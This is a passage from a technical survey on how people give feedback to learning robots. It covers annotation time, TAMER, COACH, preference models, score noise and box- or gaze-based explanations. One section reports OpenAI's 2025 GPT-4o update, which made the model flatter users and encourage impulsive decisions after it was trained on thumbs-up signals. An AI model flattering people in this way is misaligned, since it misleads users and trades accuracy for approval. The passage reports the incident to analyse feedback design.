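| Scribbles on an object | 10.9 | 2015, *What's the Point* |
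| Outlines an object by hand | 79 | 2014, COCO |
| Speaks a seven-word sentence | 2.8 | Assumed, 150 words per minute |
| Types a seven-word sentence | 10.5 | Assumed, 40 words per minute |

These figures depend on the interface as well as the form. According to *We don't need no bounding-boxes* (2016), crowd workers needed 42 seconds per box for the ImageNet collection, six times as long as with the later method in the table. For yes-or-no answers, *Visual Genome* (2016) describes a rapid-judgement interface that made checking objects about ten times as fast as taking a majority vote among three workers.

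Enough yes-or-no answers can also replace a mask. Cheng and colleagues combined a box with ten questions about random points inside it, which takes 16 seconds per object. Networks trained on this information reached 94% to 98% of their accuracy with full masks, although a program had derived the answers from existing masks. Benenson and Ferrari (2022), in *From colouring-in to pointillism*, left out the box and collected 22.6 million point labels from people, at about a second per keystroke. This works well for building a training set but is less suitable for a robot that is waiting for one mask.

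### Masks with a machine's help

Spending 79 seconds drawing an outline by hand is now mostly unnecessary, because a *promptable segmentation model* can turn a click, a box or a phrase into a mask, which the person then accepts or corrects. The best known are Meta's Segment Anything models (SAM).

In *Segment Anything* (2023), professional annotators clicked on an object and refined the proposed mask with more clicks, a brush or an eraser. The average time per mask fell from 34 to 14 seconds as the team retrained the model on the new masks, then rose back to 34 seconds when the annotators moved on to less prominent objects. The 14-second average slightly understates the time needed, because the team encouraged annotators to go to the next image once a mask took more than 30 seconds.

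*SAM 2* (2024) extended the first SAM to video. Annotators took 37.8 seconds per frame when they marked every frame separately with the first SAM and pixel-precise tools. SAM 2 carries a mask from one frame to the next, which reduced the average to 4.5 seconds. But annotators edited only 19% of the frames, so they spent about 24 seconds per edited frame, including the time to check the others. A robot's camera also produces video, so this method could save the owner from marking the same apple many times. It works less well on small objects, for which about 73% of the masks closely matched those made frame by frame, compared with all of the masks for large objects.

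SAM 3 takes a short phrase and marks every object in the image that matches it. The times below are for the food and drink photographs, which neither SAM 3 nor the AI checkers had trained on. Each time covers all the matching objects in an image, not just one mask.

| Help for the annotator | Item present (s) | Item absent (s) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 236 | 71 |
| Masks proposed by SAM 3 | 205 | 70 |
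| Proposed masks, people check them in separate steps | 207 | 30 |
| Proposed masks, AI models check them first | 152 | 6 |

The proposed masks alone saved only 13% of the time when the item was present, and almost nothing when it was absent. Splitting up and automating the checks saved much more. In video, annotators took longer with the proposals (3,221 seconds per video and phrase, up from 2,307), though they also marked 9% more objects. According to Meta, a later version, SAM 3.1, processes all tracked objects together. This saves computing time, but the person still has to check the result.

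The savings also depend on the images. In *SurgSLOT* (2025), help from a model raised the rate for surgical videos from 3 to 26 masks per minute. *Segment Anything Model for automated image data annotation* (2024) reports a saving of only 33% for chest X-rays and finds that savings are largest for objects with clear edges and strong contrast. Savings are therefore probably larger for an apple on a white counter than for a glass bowl in a sink.

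A single click is often ambiguous, since it could mean the apple, its stalk or the whole fruit bowl. This is still a problem in newer versions of SAM. After one click, SAM 3's masks overlap the intended ones by 66% on average across 37 datasets, about the same as SAM 2.1's. After three clicks, the overlap is 81%. A robot that receives one-click masks may therefore do no better than the one that received rough masks in *Good Time to Ask*.

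### Effort beyond seconds

Drawing can be more tiring than watching for the same length of time. The usual way to measure this workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Hart and Staveland published in 1988. People rate a task for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Researchers usually combine the ratings into a score from 0 to 100.

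*Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) comes closest to comparing the three forms. The study measured response times and used one question from the NASA-TLX, about frustration, along with other scales. Half of the 144 participants worked with captions for photographs. They gave a caption a thumbs up or down, chose the better of two captions, typed a one-word caption, or marked the squares of a grid that best justified a caption. The other half worked with a simulated lunar lander. They judged one flight, chose between two, flew the lander themselves, or marked the best stretch of a flight with a slider.

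Marking took the longest in both tasks. Participants rated it the most demanding, the most frustrating and the hardest to use, and ranked it last. Typing a word took significantly longer than giving a thumbs up or down, but only after Koppol and colleagues removed outliers. People were more confident in the words they typed than in any other kind of answer. With the lander, choosing between two flights took longer than judging one, presumably because participants had to watch two videos.

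These results suggest that a shorter answer is not always easier to give. Zou and colleagues describe people who offer only minimal guidance, such as binary judgements or ratings, as "lazy" users, but some of those judgements are hard work. The results for marking are harder to interpret. Participants had to decide which parts of the image *justified* a caption, which is harder than finding an apple, so they probably spent some of the extra time deciding rather than marking. Marking also appeared easier on one measure. Participants had to press a key whenever a circle turned pink, and in the caption task they reacted fastest while marking, which would normally indicate a lower mental load. Koppol and colleagues suggest that the longer task gave participants more opportunities to notice the circle.

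A more recent study, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), used the full NASA-TLX. Its 12 participants compared pairs of clips in which a robot arm carried a cup of coffee, and had to keep four aims in mind, such as holding the cup upright and staying away from a laptop. In some rounds, the robot told them which aim it was unsure about and asked them to focus on it. This significantly reduced the workload, so a better question can make deciding easier without changing the form of feedback.

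Merker and colleagues also compared these rounds with earlier data from 12 other people, who had corrected a robot by moving its arm. Choosing between clips was far less physically demanding (3.8 against 31.7). Overall workload was also lower (17.4 against 24.2), but that difference could be due to chance, and it shrank from 6.8 to 2.6 points when physical demand was left out. People also use such scales differently, which makes a comparison between two small groups unreliable. The study supports the claim that a binary choice is physically easy, but doesn't show that such a choice is mentally easier than a demonstration.

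### A search of 100 steps

With masks, the robot in *Good Time to Ask* used about 35% of its actions for questions, so in a 100-step search the owner would have to answer about 35. To estimate the total time this takes, we assume that turning to the screen and taking in the image adds three seconds to each answer, and that deciding what to say adds another second when the answer is a sentence.

The last column in the table divides the owner's minutes per search by the gain in mean success rate over a robot without feedback. That gain was 4.6 points for yes-or-no answers, 31.7 for masks and 38.3 for sentences.

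| Form of feedback | Seconds per question | Minutes per search | Minutes per extra success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 4 | 2.3 | 50 |
| Sentence, spoken | 6.8 | 4.0 | 10 |
| Sentence, typed | 14.5 | 8.5 | 22 |
| Sentence, drafted by a model and approved | 6 | 3.5 | 9 |
| Mask, by hand | 82 | 47.8 | 151 |
| Mask, with SAM at 14 seconds | 17 | 9.9 | 31 |
| Mask, from one click and approved | 6.4 | 3.7 | 12 |

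Yes-or-no answers take the least time per search, but they helped the robot so little that their time per extra success is among the highest. The figure of 50 minutes is very uncertain, since a small change in the success rate would change it a lot. But even if yes-or-no answers raised success by ten points, each extra success would take 23 minutes, more than twice as long as with spoken sentences.

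Machine help changes the ranking of masks more than that of the other forms. Masks drawn by hand take the person twenty times as long per search as yes-or-no answers. If the person only has to click once and approve the result, masks take 1.6 times as long. The table is based on the assumption that one-click masks are as useful as perfect ones. If they only help as much as the rough masks did, each extra success takes 19 minutes of the person's time instead of 12.

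For sentences, a vision-language model could write a draft for the owner to approve. The table allows two seconds to read the draft and one to answer, which is much faster than typing but hardly faster than speaking. *HiFi-UMI* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for robot training data, in which AI models label the recordings and people concentrate on doubtful cases, checking that the descriptions match the images. With this kind of help, the person gives a yes-or-no signal while the robot receives a sentence or a mask. The time needed stays low only if the drafts are usually right, since the person has to correct each one they reject.

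These estimates depend heavily on several assumptions. One is that the apple is in view at every question. If it is out of view at 15 of the 35, the owner can answer each of those with a single keystroke, and the time needed for hand-drawn masks falls from 48 to 28 minutes. Another is that turning to the screen takes three seconds. If getting to it takes 30 seconds because the owner is in another room, a search takes 18 minutes of the owner's time with yes-or-no answers and 20 with spoken sentences, so choosing between them makes little difference.

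The third is that the robot asks equally often with every form. When both the object and the kitchen were new, the robot's successful routes were roughly twice as long, relative to the shortest route, with yes-or-no answers as with sentences. If the robot with yes-or-no answers also asked twice as many questions, its search would take 4.7 minutes of the owner's time, more than the 4.0 minutes for spoken sentences.

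## Learning from yes-or-no signals

In *Good Time to Ask*, the robot asks a factual question, such as whether an apple is in view, and the answer added little to its success. Most research on binary signals instead concerns evaluative feedback, in which a person watches the agent and judges a single action, judges a whole episode, or picks the better of two clips. The agent must then use the judgement to change its policy, and the methods for doing this make different assumptions about what the person means.

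### Predicting the next mark

TAMER is a method for people who can judge behaviour but can't program it. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, designed it so that the agent learns to predict the person's marks and takes the action with the highest prediction. At every time step, the agent does the following:

1. It collects any marks the person has given since the last step, for example +1 for "good" and −1 for "bad".
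2. If there is a mark, it compares the mark with its prediction and moves the prediction part of the way towards it.
3. It looks at the new situation, predicts the mark for each possible action, and takes the action with the highest prediction.

Suppose the robot predicts a mark of 0.2 for turning left at the kitchen door, and its owner presses "good", which counts as 1. The error is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If the robot corrects a tenth of the error, its prediction rises to 0.28. If the owner presses nothing, the prediction stays the same, because the owner may have stopped paying attention or already be satisfied.

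An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm would treat the marks as rewards and look for the behaviour with the largest total. A robot praised for every step towards the apple could then walk back and forth to collect more praise. Knox and Stone argue that adding up the marks is also unnecessary, because the person considers an action's consequences before judging it. The mark is therefore a judgement of what the agent has just done.

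The agent still has to work out which action the person meant. In Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car rocks back and forth to get out of a valley, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, faster than anyone can react. Knox and Stone assumed that a signal refers to a moment between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, and that all moments in that window are equally likely. An action that lasted from 0.45 to 0.3 seconds before the signal therefore gets 0.15/0.4 = 37.5% of the credit.

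TAMER learns quickly but stops improving early. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared an average of 66 lines per game. The strongest algorithms that learned without a trainer had made no progress by then, but after thousands of games they cleared hundreds of thousands of lines. Most of the trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could make the agent any better.

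### Marks that depend on current behaviour

TAMER works best if the same action earns roughly the same rating every time. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether it does, using a virtual dog that had to walk to a goal without crossing certain cells. For two episodes, each participant saw a dog that behaved badly, tolerably or well. In the third episode every dog took the same tolerable detour, and participants rated each step from −50 to 50. People whose dog had improved from bad to tolerable gave the first step a median rating of +24. The median was −23.5 among those whose dog had already been tolerable and −18 among those whose dog had been good.

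A mark of this kind resembles what reinforcement learning calls the *advantage* of an action:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here *V* is the total reward the agent can expect from situation *s* under its current policy π, and *Q* is the total it can expect if it first takes action *a* and then follows the policy. Suppose walking through the forbidden cells is worth 1, the detour 2 and the shortest permitted route 3. While the dog nearly always walks through the forbidden cells, *V* is about 1 and the detour's advantage is about 2 − 1 = +1. Once the dog nearly always takes the best route, *V* is about 3 and the detour's advantage is about 2 − 3 = −1.

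COACH, the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea, uses the mark *f* directly to change the policy:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, f \, \frac{\nabla_\theta \, \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}$$

The policy's parameters are θ, and α sets the size of the change. The gradient ∇π is the direction to change θ that makes the action more likely, so "good" makes the agent repeat the action more often and "bad" less often. Dividing by the action's current probability compensates for frequent actions receiving more feedback.

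With COACH, a small wheeled robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, such as following a ball or driving back and forth between a ball and a cylinder. But the trainer was one of the researchers and knew how to use the algorithm well. With TAMER, the robot learned the three simpler behaviours but not the two that combined several steps, and it tended to forget earlier lessons.

MacGlashan and colleagues constructed a case in which praise made a robot trained with TAMER abandon the action being praised. They praised the robot with many rapid key presses for staying put when it saw the ball, then praised it for driving forward when it saw the cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed. They praised it once more, with a single press, and it drove off. TAMER had learned to predict a large reward for staying, so the single press lowered that prediction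 below its prediction for driving. COACH avoids this problem because any praise makes an action more likely.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) presents Deep COACH, which extends COACH to raw camera images in the game Minecraft. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant of COACH converges if every mark equals the advantage. People can't meet this condition exactly because they have to guess the agent's policy from its behavior.

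People also differ in how they use yes-or-no signals. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) reports that some trainers mostly praise correct actions and ignore wrong ones, while others mostly punish. Silence can mean approval or disapproval, depending on the instructions trainers receive. An easy precaution is to tell them what silence will mean and program the agent to interpret it the same way.

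### One label for a whole episode

Marking individual actions requires someone to watch the whole episode closely. A success label is one yes-or-no answer at the end, such as whether the robot found the apple. The agent then has to work out which of its actions were responsible for the result.

Du and colleagues do this by giving every combination of situation and action an unknown reward. They assume that the total reward *R* determines how likely the person is to say yes:

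$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-R}}$$

After each episode, the algorithm looks for the rewards that best explain all the labels so far. It then adds small random changes to those rewards, which makes the agent try different things, and computes the best policy for the changed rewards.

Long episodes are hard to learn from because this curve is almost flat at both ends. Suppose one policy earns a total of 10 per episode and another earns 8. The person says yes to the first in 99.995% of episodes and to the second in 99.97%, so the agent would need thousands of labels to notice any difference. If the person instead judges each episode in ten equal stretches, the policies earn 1 and 0.8 per stretch, and the person says yes to 73% and 69% of stretches, which are much easier to tell apart.

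The theory makes this precise in terms of *regret*, the total reward the agent loses while learning, compared with always following the best policy. The upper bound on regret contains the factor

$$\exp\left(\frac{H\, r_{\max}}{2m}\right)$$

where *H* is the number of steps in an episode, *r*ₘₐₓ is the largest possible reward per step and *m* is the number of stretches the person judges. Du and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can avoid an exponential factor of nearly this size. In their simulations *H* was 100 and *r*ₘₐₓ was 0.5, which gives these values:

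| Labels per episode | Exponential factor in the bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 72 billion |
| 5 | 148 |
| 10 | 12 |
| 20 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 1.3 |

These factors come from a worst-case bound, so a real agent with one label per episode won't necessarily do billions of times worse. But regret in the simulations rose steeply as the number of labels fell from 20 to 1. The table also shows where extra labels stop being worth the person's time. Going from 5 to 20 labels shrinks the factor about fortyfold, while going from 20 to 100 shrinks it less than threefold and takes five times as many answers.

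The result assumes a limited number of situations and actions, episodes of the same length, and equal stretches. It also assumes that each action in a given situation has a fixed expected reward and that the person's answers follow the curve above. This last assumption fits badly with the virtual dog experiment, in which people judged the dog against its earlier behaviour. If people raise their standards as the agent improves, their answers may stay mixed for longer, which would reduce the problem of identical labels. But the algorithm assumes a fixed standard, so it would interpret those answers incorrectly.

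### Choosing the better of two clips

In a comparison, the person doesn't need a fixed standard for what counts as good. The usual way to learn from comparisons is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952. A reward model scores every step of two clips, A and B, and adds up the scores to get *R*_A and *R*_B. The model then gives the probability that the person prefers A:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

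Training makes the person's actual choices as probable as possible by minimising the *loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the clip the person chose:

$$L = -\ln P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

Suppose the reward model gives clip A a total reward of 2 and clip B a total reward of 1. The model's predicted probability that the person prefers A is then 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73. If the person chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the person chooses B, the loss is −ln 0.27 = 1.31, so the surprising answer changes the model more.

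In the first case, training raises A's score and lowers B's, each in proportion to 0.27, the difference between 1 and the predicted probability. If both scores move by half that amount, A's becomes 2.13 and B's becomes 0.87. The predicted probability then rises to 0.78 and the loss falls to 0.25.

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. If both scores were ten points higher, it would be the same, so a single comparison doesn't show whether both clips were good or both were bad. The method can work with few comparisons, though. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues describe work by Christiano and colleagues (2017) in which people compared clips of one to two seconds, and the number of comparisons was as low as 1% of the number of actions the agent took.

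Longer and more varied episodes are harder to compare. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team worked with agents that followed spoken or typed requests in a simulated playroom, where no two five-minute episodes were alike. The team therefore had people mark moments of progress or error within a single episode, about 14 per episode. It turned each mark into a Bradley-Terry comparison between an earlier and a later moment. The later moment should score higher after a "good" mark and lower after a "bad" one. The agent's reward for each step was the change in score.

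### Why an answer carries less than one bit

A yes or no carries a full bit only if both answers were equally likely beforehand and the answer is always correct. If one answer is more common, the average information per answer is the *entropy*

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where *p* is the share of "good" answers. For shares of 93% and 78%, this gives

$$H(0.93) = 0.93 \times 0.105 + 0.07 \times 3.84 = 0.10 + 0.27 = 0.37$$

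$$H(0.78) = 0.78 \times 0.358 + 0.22 \times 2.18 = 0.28 + 0.48 = 0.76$$

An agent that receives "good" 93% of the time can predict most of the answers, so each answer carries about 0.37 bits of information on average. When 78% of the answers are "good", each carries about twice as much.

Mistakes reduce the information further. In *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"* (Yu, Aronson and colleagues, 2023), 45 crowd workers marked each of 100 three-second clips of a robot arm reaching for a button as good or bad. When they judged the clips again, without being told they were repeats, they gave the same mark only 76.3% of the time. If every answer had the same independent chance of being wrong, this would correspond to an error rate of about 14%. Even with equal numbers of "good" and "bad", an answer would then carry only 1 − *H*(0.14) ≈ 0.42 bits. Some workers may have changed their standards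 rather than made mistakes, but this causes the same difficulty for an agent that expects consistent marks.

### Asking for answers or waiting for them

The shares of 93% and 78% come from an experiment in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, October 2026). Participants sorted crates in a virtual-reality workshop while a robot carried the crates around them. They also judged, with a thumbs up or down, whether the robot kept enough distance from people and other robots. For 21 of the 44 participants, the question appeared after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt. The other 23 could open it whenever they wanted.

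| | Prompted | Unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per person | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| Share of thumbs up | 93% | 78% |
| Bits per answer, from the shares | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Bits per person | 3.4 | 4.0 |

The last two rows are not from the study. They are rough because they assume that all participants in a group had the same habits, and because entropy also counts variation from mistakes. Still, they suggest that the unprompted group may have provided slightly more information with just over half as many answers.

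Coroiu and colleagues instead measured usefulness by comparing participants' thumbs-up or thumbs-down answers with a questionnaire, completed after the session, about how safe they had felt. The answers matched the questionnaire more closely among participants who chose when to answer than among those who were prompted. The estimated difference between the groups was 1.0 on the scale of the statistical model, with a 95% probability of lying between 0.13 and 1.9. There was weak evidence that unprompted answers also better reflected physical danger, measured by how soon the robot would have hit the person.

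Coroiu and colleagues found no credible difference in mental workload or time per answer, and conclude that prompting yields more data without additional effort. But if each answer takes the same time, giving 9.2 answers takes about 75% longer than giving 5.2. The workload estimate was also imprecise, so a moderate difference in either direction remains possible.

The prompt may explain part of the result. It appeared just as the robot completed a delivery, which may have put people in a generous mood. The robots also stopped automatically before a collision, so their distance was always technically "sufficient", even if it made someone uncomfortable. A prompt right after a close pass might have worked better. No robot learned from the answers, so the study doesn't show which group's answers would have trained a better robot. Waiting for people to speak up also risks getting no feedback,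 and Coroiu and colleagues had to exclude four further participants who never gave any.

### Scores from 0 to 10

A score from 0 to 10 can carry up to log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits, compared with one bit for a yes-or-no signal, and it distinguishes a slightly clumsy movement from a disastrous one. Scoring this way also seems to take hardly any more time. In the study by Yu and colleagues, a second group of 45 workers scored the same clips from 0 to 10 in just under 30 minutes on average, about half a minute longer than the group that gave binary marks.

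The scores seem to contain usable information beyond good and bad, although the usual objection is that they are noisier than binary marks. The second group gave a repeated clip exactly the same score only 25.2% of the time, against 76.3% for binary marks. Agreement rises to 77.7% if scores within two points of each other count as equal. This allowance is generous on an 11-point scale, but two random scores would fall that close only about 40% of the time, while two random binary marks would agree 50% of the time.

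Drift and personal habits are harder to deal with. Between the first and second viewing, 27 of the 45 people giving scores changed their pattern of answers significantly, compared with 15 of the 45 giving binary marks. People also used the scale differently, so a 6 could be praise from one person and criticism from another.

Yu and colleagues then trained a separate TAMER agent on each person's feedback. Agents trained on raw scores, with only 5 subtracted to make low scores negative, did no better than those trained on binary marks. On average they did slightly worse, by 0.9 points on a scale from −50 to 14. The team's own method, STEADY, sorts each person's scores as they come in into a high group, treated as "good", and a low group, treated as "bad". It gives more weight to scores far from the other group. Agents trained this way beat those trained on binary marks by 4.2 points.

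The evidence therefore favors graded scores only when they are corrected for each person. That evidence comes from one simple task so far, and the team developed and tested STEADY on the same data. Anyone who can't rescale each person's scores loses little by asking for a yes or no instead.

### Thumbs up in ChatGPT

A signal can be easy to collect, plentiful and fairly consistent and still reward the wrong behaviour. OpenAI described such a case in two statements in spring 2025. On 24 and 25 April, it released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

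Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI considers this signal generally useful, since a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and the company believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Its early assessment is that several of the changes may have contributed, though each had looked beneficial on its own.

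OpenAI's tests before the release didn't stop the sycophantic version, and none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and OpenAI went with the users' judgement. Such trials measure the share of thumbs up, among other things, so training and testing relied partly on the same kind of judgement. A larger trial would probably have produced the same wrong result with more statistical confidence.

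By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release.

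A thumbs up doesn't record whether the answer was correct or merely pleasant, so an agent could learn to treat agreement with the user as a sign of a correct answer. A written comment could make that distinction, but only if the user noticed the flattery and minded it. A user who enjoys being agreed with would probably write an approving comment too.

### When a yes or no is enough

Binary signals work well when people can easily judge an outcome, even if they couldn't produce or explain it. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) combined TAMER with a deep neural network and had people train agents to play the Atari game Bowling, where anyone can see whether the pins fall. After 15 minutes of feedback, the agents often scored higher than their trainers. Several reinforcement learning methods without a human trainer had reached only 35 to 70 points out of 270 after days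 of training.

They also suit tasks in which many people can answer cheaply, because independent mistakes cancel out. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues describe a method called Advise, which estimates the probability that an action is good from the number of "right" marks minus the number of "wrong" ones, *d*:

$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{C^{d}}{C^{d} + (1-C)^{d}}$$

Here *C* is the probability that a single mark is correct. If *C* is 80%, one mark gives 80% certainty, a lead of two gives 94% and a lead of three gives 98%. Extra marks only help if people make different mistakes. If most of them like flattery, as some ChatGPT users apparently did, more marks make the agent more certain of the wrong conclusion.

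DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team collected 5.1 million marks on its playroom agents. Training with these marks roughly doubled the success rate on a test in which the agent had to put one object next to another. In live sessions, people judged the agent successful 89% of the time, which was 93% of the rate for humans in the same role. The agent had already learned, by imitating people, to move around, handle objects and answer questions, so the marks mainly had to show which of its existing behaviours worked better.

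Such prior knowledge makes each yes-or-no answer more useful. If a robot has narrowed down the reasons for a failure to eight equally likely ones, three well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to find the right one. If it has no idea where the problem is in a 300-by-300-pixel frame, it needs up to 17 questions to find the pixel, while a person could click on it in 2.4 seconds.

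## Learning from marked regions of an image

A mark shows an agent where to look, but the agent also has to know what the mark is for. Suppose a robot's owner outlines the apple on the counter. The outline may identify the robot's target. The robot then takes it in together with the camera image and heads for the apple, as the agent did with the masks in *Good Time to Ask*. Or the outline may explain why the owner has just judged a left turn to be good. The robot then uses it during training to work out which part of the image made the turn a good one.

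The robot needs the outline whenever it works if the outline is an input, but only during training if it is an explanation.

### Explaining a judgement

*Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, NeurIPS 2021) introduced EXPAND, an early method for learning from such explanations. A person watches a replay, marks an action as good or bad, and draws boxes around the objects that mattered. For example, the person might box a stop sign to explain why braking was good.

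The agent is a *deep Q-network*, a neural network that estimates *Q*, the expected total reward, for every action and usually takes the action with the highest value. The person's judgement changes these values through the *advantage loss*:

$$L_A = \begin{cases} \max_{a'} Q(s,a') - Q(s,a) & \text{if } a \text{ is marked good} \\ Q(s,a) - \left(\max_{a' \neq a} Q(s,a') - m\right) & \text{if } a \text{ is marked bad and has the highest value} \\ 0 & \text{if } a \text{ is marked bad and another action has a higher value} \end{cases}$$

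Here *s* is the situation, *a* is the judged action and *m* is a small margin, 0.05 in the experiments. Suppose the robot values turning left at 0.60, going forward at 0.50 and turning right at 0.20. If the owner marks going forward as good, the loss is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10, and training brings the two values together. If the owner marks turning left as bad, the loss is 0.60 − (0.50 − 0.05) = 0.15. Marking turning right as bad changes nothing, because the robot already values another action more.

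"Good" therefore means that no other action is better, regardless of how well the agent currently behaves. This definition differs from COACH's and fits poorly with the results of the virtual dog experiment, in which people's ratings depended on the dog's earlier behaviour.

The boxes are used to make altered copies of the image. EXPAND keeps everything inside the boxes sharp and blurs the rest in five ways, from slight to strong. Each copy is

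$$f(x) = M \odot x + (1 - M) \odot G(x)$$

where *x* is the image, *G*(*x*) is a blurred version of it, *M* is 1 inside the boxes and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The equation printed in the paper has *M* and 1 − *M* the other way round. It would blur the marked objects and keep the background sharp, which contradicts the paper's own text and example image, so the version above corrects it.

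The advantage loss applies to the blurred copies too, so one judgement trains the network on six versions of the scene. The *invariance loss* then penalises the network if its action values change when only the background has changed:

$$L_I = \frac{1}{5n} \sum_{k=1}^{5} \sum_{a} \left| Q(s,a) - Q(f_k(s),a) \right|$$

Here *fₖ*(*s*) is the *k*-th of the five blurred copies and *n* is the number of actions. Suppose the robot has learned to look for the blue bowl next to the apple, and the bowl is outside the owner's box. In one copy, blurring the bowl lowers the value of turning left from 0.60 to 0.30 and does not change the other two values. The average difference for that copy is 0.30/3 = 0.10. Training reduces this difference by making the values depend less on the bowl.

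A network whose output didn't depend on the image at all would have an invariance loss of zero, so the boxes can't replace the judgements. EXPAND adds the two losses, weighting the advantage loss by 1 and the invariance loss by 0.1. The agent also learns from the game's ordinary rewards.

### What the boxes added

In most of the tests, a trained agent supplied the judgements and a hand-written program drew the boxes. In the Atari game Pong and in Pixel-Taxi, a grid game about delivering the right passenger, EXPAND learned to play almost perfectly with about 35% fewer samples than agents that received only judgements. In a shortened version of the racing game Enduro, it reached a score of 60 after 80,000 steps, while a deep-learning version of TAMER needed 120,000. But in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, adding boxes gave no gain over good-or-bad judgements alone. The hard part of that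 room may be finding the long sequence of moves that leads to the key, and boxes don't help much with that.

Three graduate students also trained agents on the shortened Enduro. In 30 minutes they gave an average of 2,026 judgements with boxes, compared with 2,405 without. To make up for the smaller number, each judgement with boxes had to be worth about 19% more to the agent. The agents trained with boxes clearly outperformed the others, so the boxes added more than that.

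This comparison of equal time is fair, but it covers only three runs per method on one game, and it depends on the interface. A detector had already boxed and tracked the lanes and cars, so the students mainly had to deselect whatever was irrelevant. Drawing boxes by hand at seven seconds each, they could have made only about 250 in half an hour. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) built the same shortcut into *Uni-RLHF*, a general platform for collecting feedback. The shortcut works for games with a few known objects, but less well for a kitchen drawer full of things the detector has never seen.

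### Two ways of wasting the same boxes

Guan and colleagues gave the same boxes to two methods adapted from supervised learning, and both did badly.

*Attention-Align* compares the boxes with the agent's attention map, which shows how much each part of the image contributes to its decisions, and penalises the difference at every pixel. Agents trained this way didn't learn a usable policy in any of the five tasks. Guan and colleagues suspect that matching the boxes conflicted with earning reward, in training that is already unstable. The penalty is also crude, because it trains the agent to attend to every pixel in a box, including corners that contain only background.

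*Ex-AGIL* trains a separate network to predict the boxes for unmarked images, then filters out the rest of each image before passing it to the policy. It improved on plain judgements only in Pong, where the relevant objects are two paddles and a ball. In busier games it made the agent worse, probably because predictions fail on unfamiliar images and any car the predictor misses is filtered out of the policy's input. Yuan and colleagues describe a safer design that adds the predicted map as an extra channel alongside the full colour image, so a wrong map can still mislead the policy but can't remove anything from its input.

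EXPAND avoids the problem because the finished agent sees ordinary images. Its gain didn't come simply from having more training images. When Guan and colleagues blurred whole images or cropped them at random, without using the boxes, the agents didn't improve, and in some tasks they got worse.

### Human gaze as an explanation

Attention matching has since worked on real robots. Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GazeAct*, used it to train a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a large pretrained network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Twenty people steered a robot through 40 tasks while watching its camera image on a screen, and an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The recordings give a soft region, a map *G* of how much of the person's gaze fell on each patch of the image. Training compares it with the model's own attention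 *S*:

$$L = L_{\text{action}} + \lambda \sum_j G_j \ln \frac{G_j}{S_j}$$

The first term measures how well the model copies the person's movements, and λ sets the weight of the comparison. If 80% of the person's gaze is on a cup and 20% on a plate, while the model's attention is 40% on the cup, 20% on the plate and 40% on the background, the sum is 0.8 × ln 2 + 0.2 × ln 1 = 0.55.

This is the best-measured case of a region used as an explanation, with 18 real tasks and 100 attempts per task and method. Mean success rose from 48.1% to 58.6%, and every task improved, by 3 to 25 percentage points. Half of the attempts included changes such as moved objects or new distractors, and success in these rose by about as much, from 40.3% to 50.3%. Once trained, the robot works without an eye tracker.

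For six of the tasks, Pani and colleagues also varied the weight and replaced the human gaze with other targets:

| Attention target | Mean success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 59.5 |
| Human gaze, λ = 0.001 | 73.5 |
| Human gaze, λ = 0.01 | 58.0 |
| Human gaze, λ = 10 | 38.0 |
| Gaze predicted by a program | 67.2 |
| Centre of the image | 55.5 |
| Whole image equally | 49.5 |

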